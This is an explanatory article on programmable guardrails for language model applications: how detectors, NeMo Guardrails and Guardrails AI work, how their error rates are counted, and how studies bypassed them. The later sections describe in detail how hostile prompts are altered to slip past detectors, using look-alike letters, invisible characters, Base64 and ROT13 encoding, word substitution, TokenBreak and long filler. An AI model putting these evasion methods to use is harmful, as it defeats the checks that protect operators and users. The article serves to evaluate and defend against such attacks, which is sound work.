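# Programmable guardrails for language model applications and how they are bypassed

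## What runtime guardrails are and how their detectors decide

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model's (LLM's) weights that inspects or steers the model's inputs, outputs or actions while people are using it. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website typically uses a general-purpose model that another company trained. The bank cannot retrain that model every time it wants to keep a subject out of the conversation or a card number out of a reply, but it can put checks around it. Some checks come as open-source toolkits that developers program themselves, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, whose rules developers write in a small language called Colang, and Guardrails AI, which runs functions called validators over a value and returns pass or fail. Others are commercial services that sit between an application and its model, which vendors often sell as "LLM firewalls". The central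 component of nearly all of them is a detector, which labels a text as allowed or not.

### One message through an application

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot why a payment failed. The application first sends the question to an input check. If it passes, the application adds its standing instructions, called the system prompt, and sends both to the model. The model writes an answer, and an output check inspects it before the customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same sequence for the company's own guardrail service, and adds that either check may pass on a cleaned version of the text. For example, a check can blank out a card number and let the rest through instead of blocking the whole text.

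Two checks are enough only if an application only chats with users. Many applications also fetch documents to answer from, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may read mail or query a database, so the model receives text that the customer never typed. Microsoft therefore defines four points at which its Foundry platform can run a check: the user's input, the call an agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview, are available only for agents, and don't run until someone configures them. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so if the agent's guardrail has no tool controls, tool calls and responses go unscanned, however strict the model's settings are.

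Safety training, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model tends to refuse certain requests. That tendency stays with the model wherever it is used. A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged. An operator can put one around any model, change it in an afternoon and log what it stops. But a guardrail can judge only the text that passes through it, and it often does so with a far smaller model than the one it protects. The two defences can also fail separately, and the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the guardrail. The number of prompts that fool a detector may therefore overstate the number that produce harmful answers.

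There are two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user tries to make a model break its safety rules. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend, and attackers often hide it in a document or web page. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) treat these as distinct threats in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, but concede that the boundary can be ambiguous. Microsoft distinguishes them by who is attacking, with the user responsible for a "user prompt attack" and a third party for a "document attack". Document attacks are difficult for a detector because the text need not look harmful. For example, a request to forward last month's invoices is ordinary when the user types it, but an attack when it appears in somebody else's email.

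Products differ in how they distinguish prompt injections from jailbreaks. Model Armor has a single filter for both. The first version of Prompt Guard, a free detector from Meta, had a separate label for injections. Meta dropped that label in the second version, which classifies text only as "benign" or "malicious", according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The second injection detector from the security company Protect AI does not cover jailbreaks, according to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*.

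### From text to verdict

The simplest detector is a pattern rule, usually a regular expression, which searches the raw characters for a fixed form, such as sixteen digits in a row or a phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions. It returns match or no match almost instantly, without running a model, but it can miss attacks that don't use the expected wording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source tool by the same author, on 8,276 attack prompts from three published benchmarks that had played no part in the tool's design. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only between 35% and 45% of the subtler injections, which contained no such wording.

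Another approach keeps a store of past attacks and scores how close each new text is to them. The software turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each check takes one embedding and one lookup. A reworded version of a known attack should score as close to the original, whereas a pattern rule can miss it. But as Munirathinam points out, an attack that resembles nothing in the store gets through.

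NVIDIA's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect also starts from embeddings but does not use a store. Hackett and colleagues describe it as a lightweight random forest over pre-trained embeddings. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers in the embedding ("is the 40th number above 0.2?"). Training on labelled examples determines the questions. At runtime each tree votes, and the share of trees voting "jailbreak" can serve as the score. Running the trees takes very little computation, so most of the computation goes into producing the embedding.

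Most of the detectors that researchers have studied belong to the BERT family. BERT is a type of small language model that reads a passage as a whole and represents it, rather than continuing it as a chatbot's model would. A developer takes a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on texts labelled harmless or hostile. The model then returns a probability for each label. Protect AI built both versions of its injection detector, from November 2023 and April 2024, on DeBERTa-v3-base, a BERT descendant with 184 million parameters. Meta built the original Prompt Guard on a multilingual relative with 86 million parameters. The second generation comes in that size and in a smaller one with 22 million parameters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the smaller model reduces latency and computation by 75% with little loss of performance. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export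 of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026), a repackaging of Protect AI's second detector, estimates that each check takes 15 to 30 milliseconds, or 8 to 20 in compressed form.

The last kind of detector is a general language model that reads the message together with a written policy and returns a verdict in words, which the application's code turns into allow or block. Changing the policy means editing a paragraph instead of assembling a training set. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) describes engineers as choosing between the flexibility of these judges and the reliability and portability of conventional guardrails, while also weighing cost and latency. Every check requires another call to a language model, and the judge has to read the attacker's text, which exposes it to instructions in that text.

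Apart from the pattern rules, these detectors work on tokens rather than characters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A common word may be a single token, while a rare or misspelt one is split into several. A detector and the model it protects usually have different tokenizers, so they may split the same string differently. Input length is also limited in tokens. Prompt Guard 2 takes in 512 tokens at a time, which is about 2,000 characters, or less than a printed page, by Google Cloud's rule of thumb of four characters per token. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The sample code that Protect AI supplies with its detector instead truncates at 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it unchanged will check only the beginning of a long document.

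A classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an attack. In Meta's examples, a friendly greeting scores 0.001 and a crude attack 1.000, so almost any threshold would separate them. Texts that score in between are harder to separate. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, and raising it does the reverse. Attackers can use the scores too. Hackett and colleagues call access white-box when an attacker can see a detector's confidence scores, for instance by downloading the same open model, and black-box when the attacker sees only a label or a blocked request.

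### Counting the mistakes

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags wrongly. An operator will usually want to know something else, namely how many of the alarms are real (the precision), and that depends on how rare attacks are. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the share of messages that are attacks, then

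precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If 10 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will, on average, catch 9.9 attacks and flag 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless messages. About ten of every eleven blocked messages are therefore harmless. For even half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

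Published test results can hide this, because test sets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. Protect AI reports an accuracy of 99.93% for its second detector on the evaluation set from training. On 20,000 prompts from datasets that it had not trained on, accuracy was 95.25%, recall 99.74% and precision 91.59%. Protect AI does not list the false positive rate, but these three figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the 10,000 messages above would produce some 930 false alarms alongside the 10 real ones, a precision of about 1%. The bank's customers may well write plainer prompts than those in the test, which would improve precision, but it would have to be much higher before anyone could let the detector block messages unsupervised.

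Harmless examples therefore matter as much as attacks when testing a detector, but many tests include few of them. Munirathinam added a detector to prompt-shield that looks for text resembling known attacks, allowing for synonyms. On one benchmark, it greatly improved detection and produced no new false alarms, but that benchmark had only 56 harmless samples. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of attacks, it produced ten new false alarms, raising the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. A test with only 56 harmless samples can easily miss an increase of that size.

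Splitting long texts also makes false alarms more likely. If each segment has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the segments err independently, a harmless document split into ten segments has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Two commercial services

Microsoft's Prompt Shields (called Azure Prompt Shield in some research) is a classifier that customers call over the internet. According to Microsoft's documentation, in the basic version the application sends the user's prompt in one field and a list of documents in another, and gets back true or false, with no score, for the prompt and for each document. In Foundry, the reply has separate values for whether the service detected an attack and whether it filtered the text, because customers can choose to annotate a request without blocking it. For agents, the only option is to annotate and block.

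The customer chooses which types of attack to look for, at which check points, and what happens when one is detected. Foundry's severity thresholds apply to content categories such as hate and violence, not to attacks. For false positives, Microsoft suggests annotating instead of blocking, or exempting trusted sources from the document scan, but neither change makes the detector more accurate. An optional feature called Spotlighting, in preview and off by default, rewrites documents in base-64, a way of encoding data in plain characters, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than what the user or operator wrote. Spotlighting does not detect attacks itself, the encoding uses more tokens, and the model occasionally mentions it in replies.

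Google's Model Armor gives the customer more to adjust. The application sends it a prompt or a response, which may be a PDF or an Office document, and Model Armor reports whether the text triggered each filter. The filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, prompt injection and jailbreaks, sensitive data and malicious links. A customer combines the filters in a template, and Google Cloud advises using separate templates for prompts and responses. An organisation can also set a floor, a minimum that every template in a project must meet.

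For most filters, the customer picks a confidence level. The names are slightly misleading, because "High" is the lenient setting, which flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything with the slightest sign of one. Google describes the risk of false positives as very low at the first setting, moderate at the middle one and high at the last, but gives no figures. It suggests starting the injection filter at medium and testing it against known good and bad examples. It also recommends first running in "inspect only" mode, which logs violations without stopping them. This is sound advice given the arithmetic above, since customers can learn their own false positive rate only from their own traffic. In blocking mode, Model Armor returns a verdict, and the calling service has to do the blocking.

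Google acknowledges two limits of Model Armor. It checks each prompt and each response separately, with no memory of the conversation, so it never checks an attack spread over several messages as a whole. It also does not decode text in Base64, hexadecimal or a cipher. Microsoft lists encoding tricks among the attacks that Prompt Shields recognises.

### A market in motion

Large security companies have been entering this business through acquisitions. Protect AI announces on its site that Palo Alto Networks, which sells network firewalls, has acquired it. According to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, the acquisition was completed on July 22, 2025, and the technology is in the Palo Alto product of that name. Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* now lists the guardrail company CalypsoAI under its new owner's name, as F5 AI Guardrails. In November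 2026 the directory had 17 products, of which 12 were commercial or cloud services and five were at least partly open source.

LLM Guard, Protect AI's free toolkit with 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners, is the clearest example of an abandoned guardrail. It was widely used, with 269,747 downloads in one 30-day period according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard*. Its last release was in May 2025, and Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that the code repository became read-only on July 9, 2026. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a replacement, but Cankurt's October 2026 product review, *LLM Guard*, also reports the archiving and a statement by Protect AI that it no longer maintains the toolkit or its models. The package still installs and runs, but nobody will retrain its detectors on new attacks, so its protection will gradually fail.

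Ben also argues that checks belong in a gateway on the network, because a library protects only the parts of an application where a developer remembered to call it. This argument serves the seller's interests, but it is fair for filters that need only the text. A gateway is less suited to enforcing rules about how a conversation should go or what form an answer must take. For teams that want to keep hosting their own checks, Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, both of which are still maintained.

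## How NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI work

NVIDIA built NeMo Guardrails to control the course of a conversation, whereas Guardrails AI tests individual texts and values. The two toolkits now overlap, but most of their differences still come from their original purposes.

### A banking question in three stages

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit's original design, which borrows from an older kind of chatbot. The designer of such a chatbot listed every intent a user might have, such as "report a lost card", and wrote out what the bot should do about each. These bots were predictable but rigid, and took a lot of work to design and update. NeMo Guardrails keeps the written-out dialogue but uses a language model to work out what the user means.

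Suppose the bank's customer writes, "Why didn't my card payment go through?" (The banking messages are illustrations. The paper's sample prompt is for a bot that answers questions about a US jobs report.) The first step is to produce a canonical form, a short natural-language label for what the message means. The developer has already supplied sample messages with their canonical forms, and the toolkit looks up those whose embeddings are closest to the new message's embedding. It puts these examples, five of them in the paper's sample, into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The model follows the pattern and writes a label for the new message, such as "ask about failed payment".

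The second stage determines what the bot does next. A Colang program consists largely of flows, which are sequences of user messages, bot messages and actions. If the label matches a flow, the toolkit reads the next step from that flow. For example, the bank might have a flow in which "ask about failed payment" leads to a database lookup. If no flow matches, the model proposes the next step, using the existing flows as a guide. In Rebedea and colleagues' example, a travel service has a flow for booking bus tickets, and the model should generate a similar one when a user wants a flight.

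In the third stage the model writes the reply, with the chosen step in its prompt. If the step is to tell the user that the bot cannot answer, the model writes a refusal.

A flow can also call a check. This one, adapted from the paper, screens every message:

```
define flow screen every message
  user ...
  $ok = execute check_jailbreak
  if not $ok
    bot remove last message
    bot inform cannot answer
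```

The first line names the flow. The second starts it whenever the user writes anything, because the three dots stand for any message. The third runs a Python function called `check_jailbreak` and stores the result in the variable `$ok`. The fourth tests whether the check rejected the message. If it did, the fifth line removes the model's reply, and the last line has the bot tell the user it can't answer.

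The toolkit executes these lines as written, but `check_jailbreak` asks a language model whether the message would make a model break its moderation policies. The value of `$ok` is therefore that model's judgment, which can be wrong. A flow about a particular subject depends on a model even to start. Suppose the bank has a flow that refuses to give investment advice. It runs only if the model labels the message as a request for investment advice. If a customer asks what a sensible person would do with £10,000, the model might choose another label, and the flow would never start or show an error. The prompt that produces the label also contains the customer's words, so a hostile customer can try to influence the label.

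The paper's code for checking replies has a cruder weakness. It prompts a model to judge whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless, and blocks the reply only if the model's answer contains the letters "no", so an answer of "it depends" lets the reply through.

### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested the labelling on 231 messages from a banking dataset, covering 77 intents. The models they used are long out of date, but the tests show where the design can go wrong. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right label for 77% of the messages. When labels with similar meanings also counted as matches, its accuracy rose to 82%, and that of gpt-3.5-turbo, which varied its wording more, rose from 38% to 73%. Accuracy also depended on the number of stored examples, and text-davinci-003 got half the labels right with only one example per intent.

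Even in the best of these results, nearly one in five messages got the wrong label, on a dataset of ordinary banking requests. A wrong label did not always lead to a wrong action, since text-davinci-003 chose the right next step for up to 84% of the messages. These error rates may be tolerable for a helpful chatbot, but they are much less so if the flow is meant to stop something.

The safety test used 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half helpful. On its own, text-davinci-003 declined to answer only 24% of the harmful prompts. The input rail raised this to 87%, and adding the output rail raised it to 97%. Together, the two rails also blocked 5% of the helpful prompts. The model could recognise most of the harmful prompts as harmful when the input rail prompted it to check them, even though it answered most of them without the rail. The rails made less difference for gpt-3.5-turbo, which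 blocked 93% of the harmful prompts on its own and about 99% with both rails.

The 5% figure is based on only 100 helpful prompts, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 11%. More importantly, the harmful prompts came from an existing collection that people had written to get past other models' training. Nobody had revised them after seeing the rails block them, so the 97% figure doesn't show how well the rails would work against an attacker who adapts.

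Rebedea and colleagues recommend combining NeMo Guardrails with a safety-trained model wherever possible rather than using it alone, especially for safety. They describe their example applications as demonstrations that need strengthening before use.

Each of the three stages needs the result of the one before, so the calls have to run in sequence. A reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary one. NVIDIA later added two faster modes for this part of the toolkit in version 0.6.0. One uses a single model call, and the other uses only embeddings.

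### NeMo Guardrails today

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now lists five kinds of rail. Input rails check the user's message, and output rails check the model's reply. Retrieval rails filter the documents an application fetches for the model to answer from. Execution rails check tool calls, including their arguments and results. (In the 2023 paper, "execution rail" meant any check that ran custom code, including the moderation checks.) Dialog rails use flows to steer the conversation, as in the three stages above.

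NVIDIA says that input and output rails are the most common. Many developers therefore probably use the toolkit mainly to run a series of detectors, such as NVIDIA's own jailbreak classifier, and make little use of the dialogue management it was built around. NVIDIA has been developing it in the same direction, and the *Release Notes* for version 0.21.0 describe IORails, a new optional engine that runs input and output rails in parallel. The toolkit falls back to the older engine if a configuration contains flows that IORails doesn't support.

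The current release in November 2026 was 0.24.1, a set of small fixes to 0.24.0. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 0.24.0, a rail can now explicitly return "allow", "block" or "transform", where older rails returned a true-or-false value or a number that the toolkit had to interpret. The notes also describe corrections to how the toolkit handles failed checks. IORails used to count an answer from the content-safety model as a pass if the software could not parse it, but now produces an error. The toolkit's server had also returned a passing result when the requested rails could not run on the messages it received. If an output rail fails while the application is streaming a reply (sending it piece by piece as the model writes), IORails now "fails closed", meaning that it stops the text. An operator running an older version should check how it handles these cases, because a broken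 check that passes everything looks the same as a working check that has found nothing wrong.

The limitations NVIDIA lists for Colang 1.0 include that it deals mainly with text, cannot run several actions at once and slows down as events accumulate. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* describes Colang 2.0 as a complete overhaul. Several flows can run in parallel and wait for particular patterns of events, which helps when, for example, an animated assistant has to move while it talks. A program now has an explicit starting point, and the syntax is closer to Python's. But NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still calls the language and its runtime a beta version, more than three years after the original paper. The basic difficulty also remains, because a better language for writing rules does not help a model interpret the user's message more accurately.

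### Guards, validators and what happens on failure

With Guardrails AI, a developer creates a Guard, which Guardrails AI's *The Guard* describes as the object that wraps the call to the model, runs the validation and keeps a history. The developer can have the Guard call the model, or make the call separately and pass the answer to the Guard. Either way, the Guard returns the raw answer, the validated answer and whether validation succeeded.

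The developer attaches one or more validators to the Guard. When a value fails, the validator returns an error message and sometimes a corrected value. The Guard then takes the on-fail action that the developer chose for that validator.

Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* demonstrates several of these actions on a message in which a man gives his name, John Doe, and his email address. The validator, *Detect PII*, uses Microsoft's Presidio software to find personally identifiable information. The table shows what each of the six main actions does when the validator finds such information, based on the definitions in *Validator OnFail Actions*.

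| Action | What the Guard does |
|---|---|
| exception | Raises an error, which the application's code has to handle |
| fix | Returns the message with placeholders instead of the name and address |
| filter | In structured data, drops the field that failed and returns the rest |
| refrain | Returns nothing |
| reask | Sends the model the error message and asks for a new answer, up to a limit the developer sets |
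| noop | Returns the message unchanged and records the failure |

A combined action tries a fix first and asks the model again only if the fixed text fails. Developers can also supply their own function.

Some of these have side effects that are easy to miss. In the John Doe example, the exception text repeats the whole message, including the name and address, so an application that logs its errors would store the data that the validator was supposed to keep out. After a fix, the Guard reports that validation passed, so a developer who wants to know how often the original text failed has to check the history. In the reask example, the model has to make up a person with an email address, but after one retry the output has placeholders instead of the invented details. Because the validator cannot distinguish a made-up person from a real one, the user gets a useless answer.

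The default action matters most because it applies whenever a developer forgets to choose one. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.6.0* explains that the company changed the default from noop to exception because new users could not tell whether their validators were working. However, its guide to on-fail actions and its Detect PII page still list noop as the default, so it is safest to set the action explicitly. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complex applications because the developer's code can then handle different failures differently. It also lists exception and noop as the only standard actions that work with streaming.

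### Exact checks and judgments

Guardrails AI's validators differ greatly in how far a developer can trust them. The catalogue on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, includes one validator that passes only texts of exactly two words and another that passes only valid JSON, a standard data format. *guardrails-ai*, Guardrails AI's description of its main package, gives a phone number pattern that accepts 123-456-7890 and rejects 1234-789-0000. Such checks apply the same rule every time, regardless of any persuasive wording in the text. But they cover only the form of a text, so a perfectly formatted reply can still give a customer the wrong balance.

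Other validators classify text by its meaning. The same package description shows one for toxic language, with a threshold of 0.5. PyPI also lists toxicity validators that use a BERT model or a prompted language model, as well as validators for politeness and jailbreaks. These are detectors like those in the previous section, and they make the same kinds of mistakes. Detect PII needs both kinds of check, because an email address has a recognisable form, but telling whether "Rose" is a customer or a flower takes some judgment.

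Developers add an exact validator, such as one for JSON, and a judged one, such as one for toxicity, with almost identical code, and both return pass or fail. This is convenient, but developers can easily forget that a pass from the JSON validator establishes that the text is valid JSON, while a pass from the toxicity validator means only that a score fell on the right side of a threshold.

### Changes and security problems in 2026

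Developers used to install validators from Guardrails AI's registry, the Guardrails Hub, and could run some of the models they use on the company's servers. The company's *Migrating to 0.11.0* announced the end of both. From version 0.11, validators are ordinary packages on PyPI, and installing them no longer requires an API key.

Sources differ on when the old registry and servers closed. The migration guide gives August 6, 2026 as the final cutoff, while AI Engineer's company profile, *Guardrails AI*, gives August 25. August 6 is better supported because it comes from the company itself, and Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* still gave that date for the servers in October, after both dates had passed.

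Customers who relied on those servers now have to run the models themselves. Guardrails AI warns that some models take tens of seconds on an ordinary processor but milliseconds on a graphics processor, so customers with live chatbots may have to pay for new hardware.

A guardrail library handles an application's prompts and replies and often runs on a machine that holds passwords and access keys, so the library itself is a tempting target for attackers. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI on May 11, 2026. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 are unaffected. NVD advises anyone who installed 0.10.1 to replace every credential accessible from that machine and to check their GitHub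 account for unauthorised changes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10. The company behind Guardrails AI found no evidence that user data had left through its own systems, but malicious code on a customer's machine could have sent data elsewhere without using those systems.

Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31233* and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) describe a flaw in the Hub's installer. When a developer installed a validator, the installer downloaded a manifest, a file describing the package, and ran the post-installation script named in the manifest without properly checking it. Anyone who could publish a malicious package to the Hub could therefore run code on the machine of every developer who installed it. The flaw affected versions up to 0.6.7, and OSV rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

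Closing the Hub removes that route, but the malicious version 0.10.1 appeared on PyPI, where the validators are now. Developers can reduce the risk by pinning the exact version their application installs and reviewing each update before adopting it, though this delays improvements to the detectors.

### Choosing between them

NeMo Guardrails is the better fit when a conversation should follow set steps. For example, a bank might want its chatbot to confirm a customer's identity before discussing a payment and to hand certain complaints to a person. Rebedea and colleagues expect dialogue systems to benefit most from Colang. The toolkit also suits applications that need checks at several points, including on fetched documents and tool calls. A developer who only wants to filter inputs and outputs can use the built-in rails and write little or no Colang.

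Guardrails AI is more useful when other software will read the model's output. If the bank uses a model to extract the date and amount from a customer's complaint and enter them in a database, exact validators can catch a missing field or an impossible amount, and reask is a simple way to have the model correct the error. The bank could also use both toolkits, since NVIDIA (2025) added an integration with Guardrails AI in version 0.16.0 of NeMo Guardrails. Colang could direct the conversation while Detect PII checks each reply for personal data.

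## Evading detectors by altering characters and words

In any toolkit, most safety checks depend on detectors. An easy way to get a hostile prompt past a detector is to reword it so that the detector misses it but the protected model can still interpret it.

### One text, two readings

If the last letter of "Hello" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, a pattern rule that searches for "Hello" won't find it, because the two letters have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that numbers every character. A trained classifier may do little better. Its tokenizer probably has a single token for "Hello" but must split the altered word into rare fragments or replace it with a token meaning "unknown", and the classifier learned little about either in training. The large model behind the detector may also receive fragments, but it will usually still recognize the greeting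 because it learned from far more text, including typos, foreign alphabets and eccentric spelling.

*SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), describes this as "the gap between what defenses inspect and what the model can read" and notes that many detectors classify only plain English.

There is evidence for both halves of the mismatch. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike letters on a BERT-family detector for AI-written text rather than attacks. The detector caught every unaltered sample, but missed 13% when about 15 characters per text were changed and 41% when about 60 were changed. Further changes made no difference. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) gave several large models school maths problems with damaged spelling. In the milder tests, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters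 still solved 81.5% of the problems with shuffled letters and 61.6% of those with typos. The damage lowered accuracy, so an attacker who alters a prompt heavily risks confusing the model as well.

### Changing characters and changing words

Character injection keeps the words but changes how a computer stores them. An attacker can swap letters for look-alikes, add accents or insert characters that take up no space on the screen. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code. In Base64, "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=", and in ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, it becomes "Uryyb". The model then has to decode the text, which is harder than reading misspelled words. An attacker can try any of these methods without knowing anything about the detector.

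Word substitution mostly changes a text's vocabulary rather than its spelling. It works because a classifier's score often depends heavily on a few words. A program measures how much each word contributes to the score, ranks the words, and replaces the highest-ranked ones with words of similar meaning until the verdict changes. The result may read slightly oddly, but the spelling can be normal. The ranking requires white-box access.

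### The test of six detectors

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tried both approaches on six detectors: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's original Prompt Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, both versions of Protect AI's injection detector, and one from Vijil. They altered 476 injection prompts and 78 jailbreak prompts with 12 character-level and 8 word-level methods.

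On injections, the character methods succeeded 20.26% of the time on average against Protect AI's second detector and 87.95% of the time against Vijil's, with the other four in between. One method, which hides text behind an emoji, reached 100%. Success rates for the word-level methods ranged more widely, from 2.76% against Prompt Guard to 95.18% against Protect AI's first detector. The most resistant detector differed between the two families of attack, and a detector's resistance to misspellings is a poor guide to its resistance to synonyms.

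Azure's service gives no scores, so Hackett and colleagues computed the ranking on an open detector and used it to choose which words to change in prompts for Azure. This approach is plausible because developers tend to train detectors on similar collections of attacks, so two detectors may well rely on the same words. They report that using this ranking improved success by as much as 11.11%.

### What the percentages count

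In this study, an attack succeeds when the detector labels the altered prompt benign, so prompts that the detector had missed before they were altered also appear to count as successes. Azure, for example, missed eight of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks (10.26%) and an average of about ten after word-level changes (12.98%). If the original eight still got through, the changes defeated Azure on only about two of the 70 prompts it had caught, or 3%.

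The 11.11% gain in the transfer result is also small in absolute terms, at one more successful prompt out of 78. That fits an increase from nine successes to ten, and it is very weak evidence that rankings from an open detector help against a closed one.

The injection rates before and after alteration seem to come from different sets of prompts, so they are not strictly comparable, and a reader cannot simply subtract the baseline. The published baseline rates don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 476, but they do out of 650. Even so, prompts that Vijil's detector already missed before alteration could account for most of its 87.95% only if it hardly worked on unaltered prompts.

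Both sets of prompts contain only attacks, so the results don't measure false alarms, and Prompt Guard's 2.76% could come partly from flagging too many prompts.

The study tests detectors on their own rather than whole frameworks, where an output rail might still stop the answer. Most of the authors work for Mindgard, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing that guardrails fail, but anyone can repeat the tests on the open detectors.

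### Whether an altered prompt still works

More importantly, Hackett and colleagues did not rigorously measure whether the altered prompts still worked on a model. A prompt that evades the detector doesn't help an attacker if the alterations also stop it from working on the model.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models trivia questions that contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a different answer. Models that had no tools and no hint about the hidden text followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. Letting them run code raised this to as much as 11%. When the system prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98% to 100% in the most susceptible cases. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page normally cannot write the system prompt, so the lower figures are more relevant to that kind of attack. But the models, which included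 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer current, and newer ones may decode such text without help.

A 100% evasion rate for hidden text therefore doesn't mean that every attack would succeed, because the model may also ignore the instructions that the detector missed.

Encoded requests have also rarely succeeded. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models with harmful requests written in Base64, in ROT13 and with all the vowels removed. On average, the attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time. Removing vowels worked best, averaging 3.5% and reaching 9% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It also leaves the text easiest to read, which suggests that many attacks failed because the models didn't understand the request rather than because they refused it. These were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. A more capable model would understand more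 of the requests and would then depend on its safety training to refuse them.

### How the tokenizer affects exposure

Some detectors are easier to evade than others because of how their tokenizers split words. BPE and WordPiece, two common types of tokenizer, build a word's tokens step by step. An extra letter in front of "Hello" can join the "H" and shift the later splits, so that the "Hello" token disappears. Unigram, a third type, compares different ways of splitting the whole word and picks the most probable, which may well separate the extra letter and keep "Hello" intact.

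*TokenBreak* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer's research team, describes an attack that exploits this difference. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) report in *The TokenBreak Attack* that detectors with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers were vulnerable and those with Unigram were not. The success rates on the study's three injection detectors were 2.09%, 11.90% and, for Unigram, 0%. These rates count only texts that the detector had caught in their original form, so they avoid the baseline problem in the Mindgard study. They are also much lower than that study's headline figures.

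HiddenLayer also tested a fix that needs no retraining. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text, and software then translates the pieces into tokens that the detector knows. This reduced the attack's mean success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%. The mean is much higher than the injection figures because it also includes attacks on toxicity and spam detectors. *TokenBreak* offers two demonstrations as evidence that altered injections still work, but in both, the model understood the altered text without carrying out an attack.

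A Unigram tokenizer does not guarantee safety. *TokenBreak* mentions an earlier method that misled Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which uses a Unigram tokenizer, though often with prompts that the protected model could not fully understand. Word-level changes also defeated Protect AI's first detector 95.18% of the time, and that detector comes from a model family with Unigram tokenizers. Any tokenizer can split a normally spelled replacement word into valid tokens, so the choice of tokenizer does not prevent this kind of change.

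### Newer detectors

Many recent guards are larger language models, which should be better at reading damaged text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 15 guards with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters on Russian requests, both clean and altered in eight ways, such as random capitals, inserted symbols and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 8% of the clean harmful requests and 15% of the altered ones, while YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B missed 10% and 21%. Alteration roughly doubled the miss rates of these two guards, but both still caught most of the altered harmful requests.

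Llama Guard 4, by contrast, missed 38% of attacks before alteration and 16% after. Its false alarms rose from 7% to 24%, though the two rates come from somewhat different mixes of harmless requests. It seems to have treated strange-looking text as a sign of danger, which stops more attacks but also flags harmless requests that are badly typed.

These results don't refute the earlier ones. The requests were in Russian and tested the guards on harmful content in general, whereas most of the 2025 prompts were injections. The alterations were also fixed in advance, without using the guards' scores. Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test and developed one of the 15 guards.

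Long inputs may be a separate weakness. *Overflip* (2026) finds that repetition can flip a detector's verdict, and notes that developers commonly train detectors on fairly short texts. In a single exploratory trial, Oblakov and colleagues found that their own guard labelled a harmful request safe when about 80,000 tokens of filler surrounded it.

### Cleaning the text first

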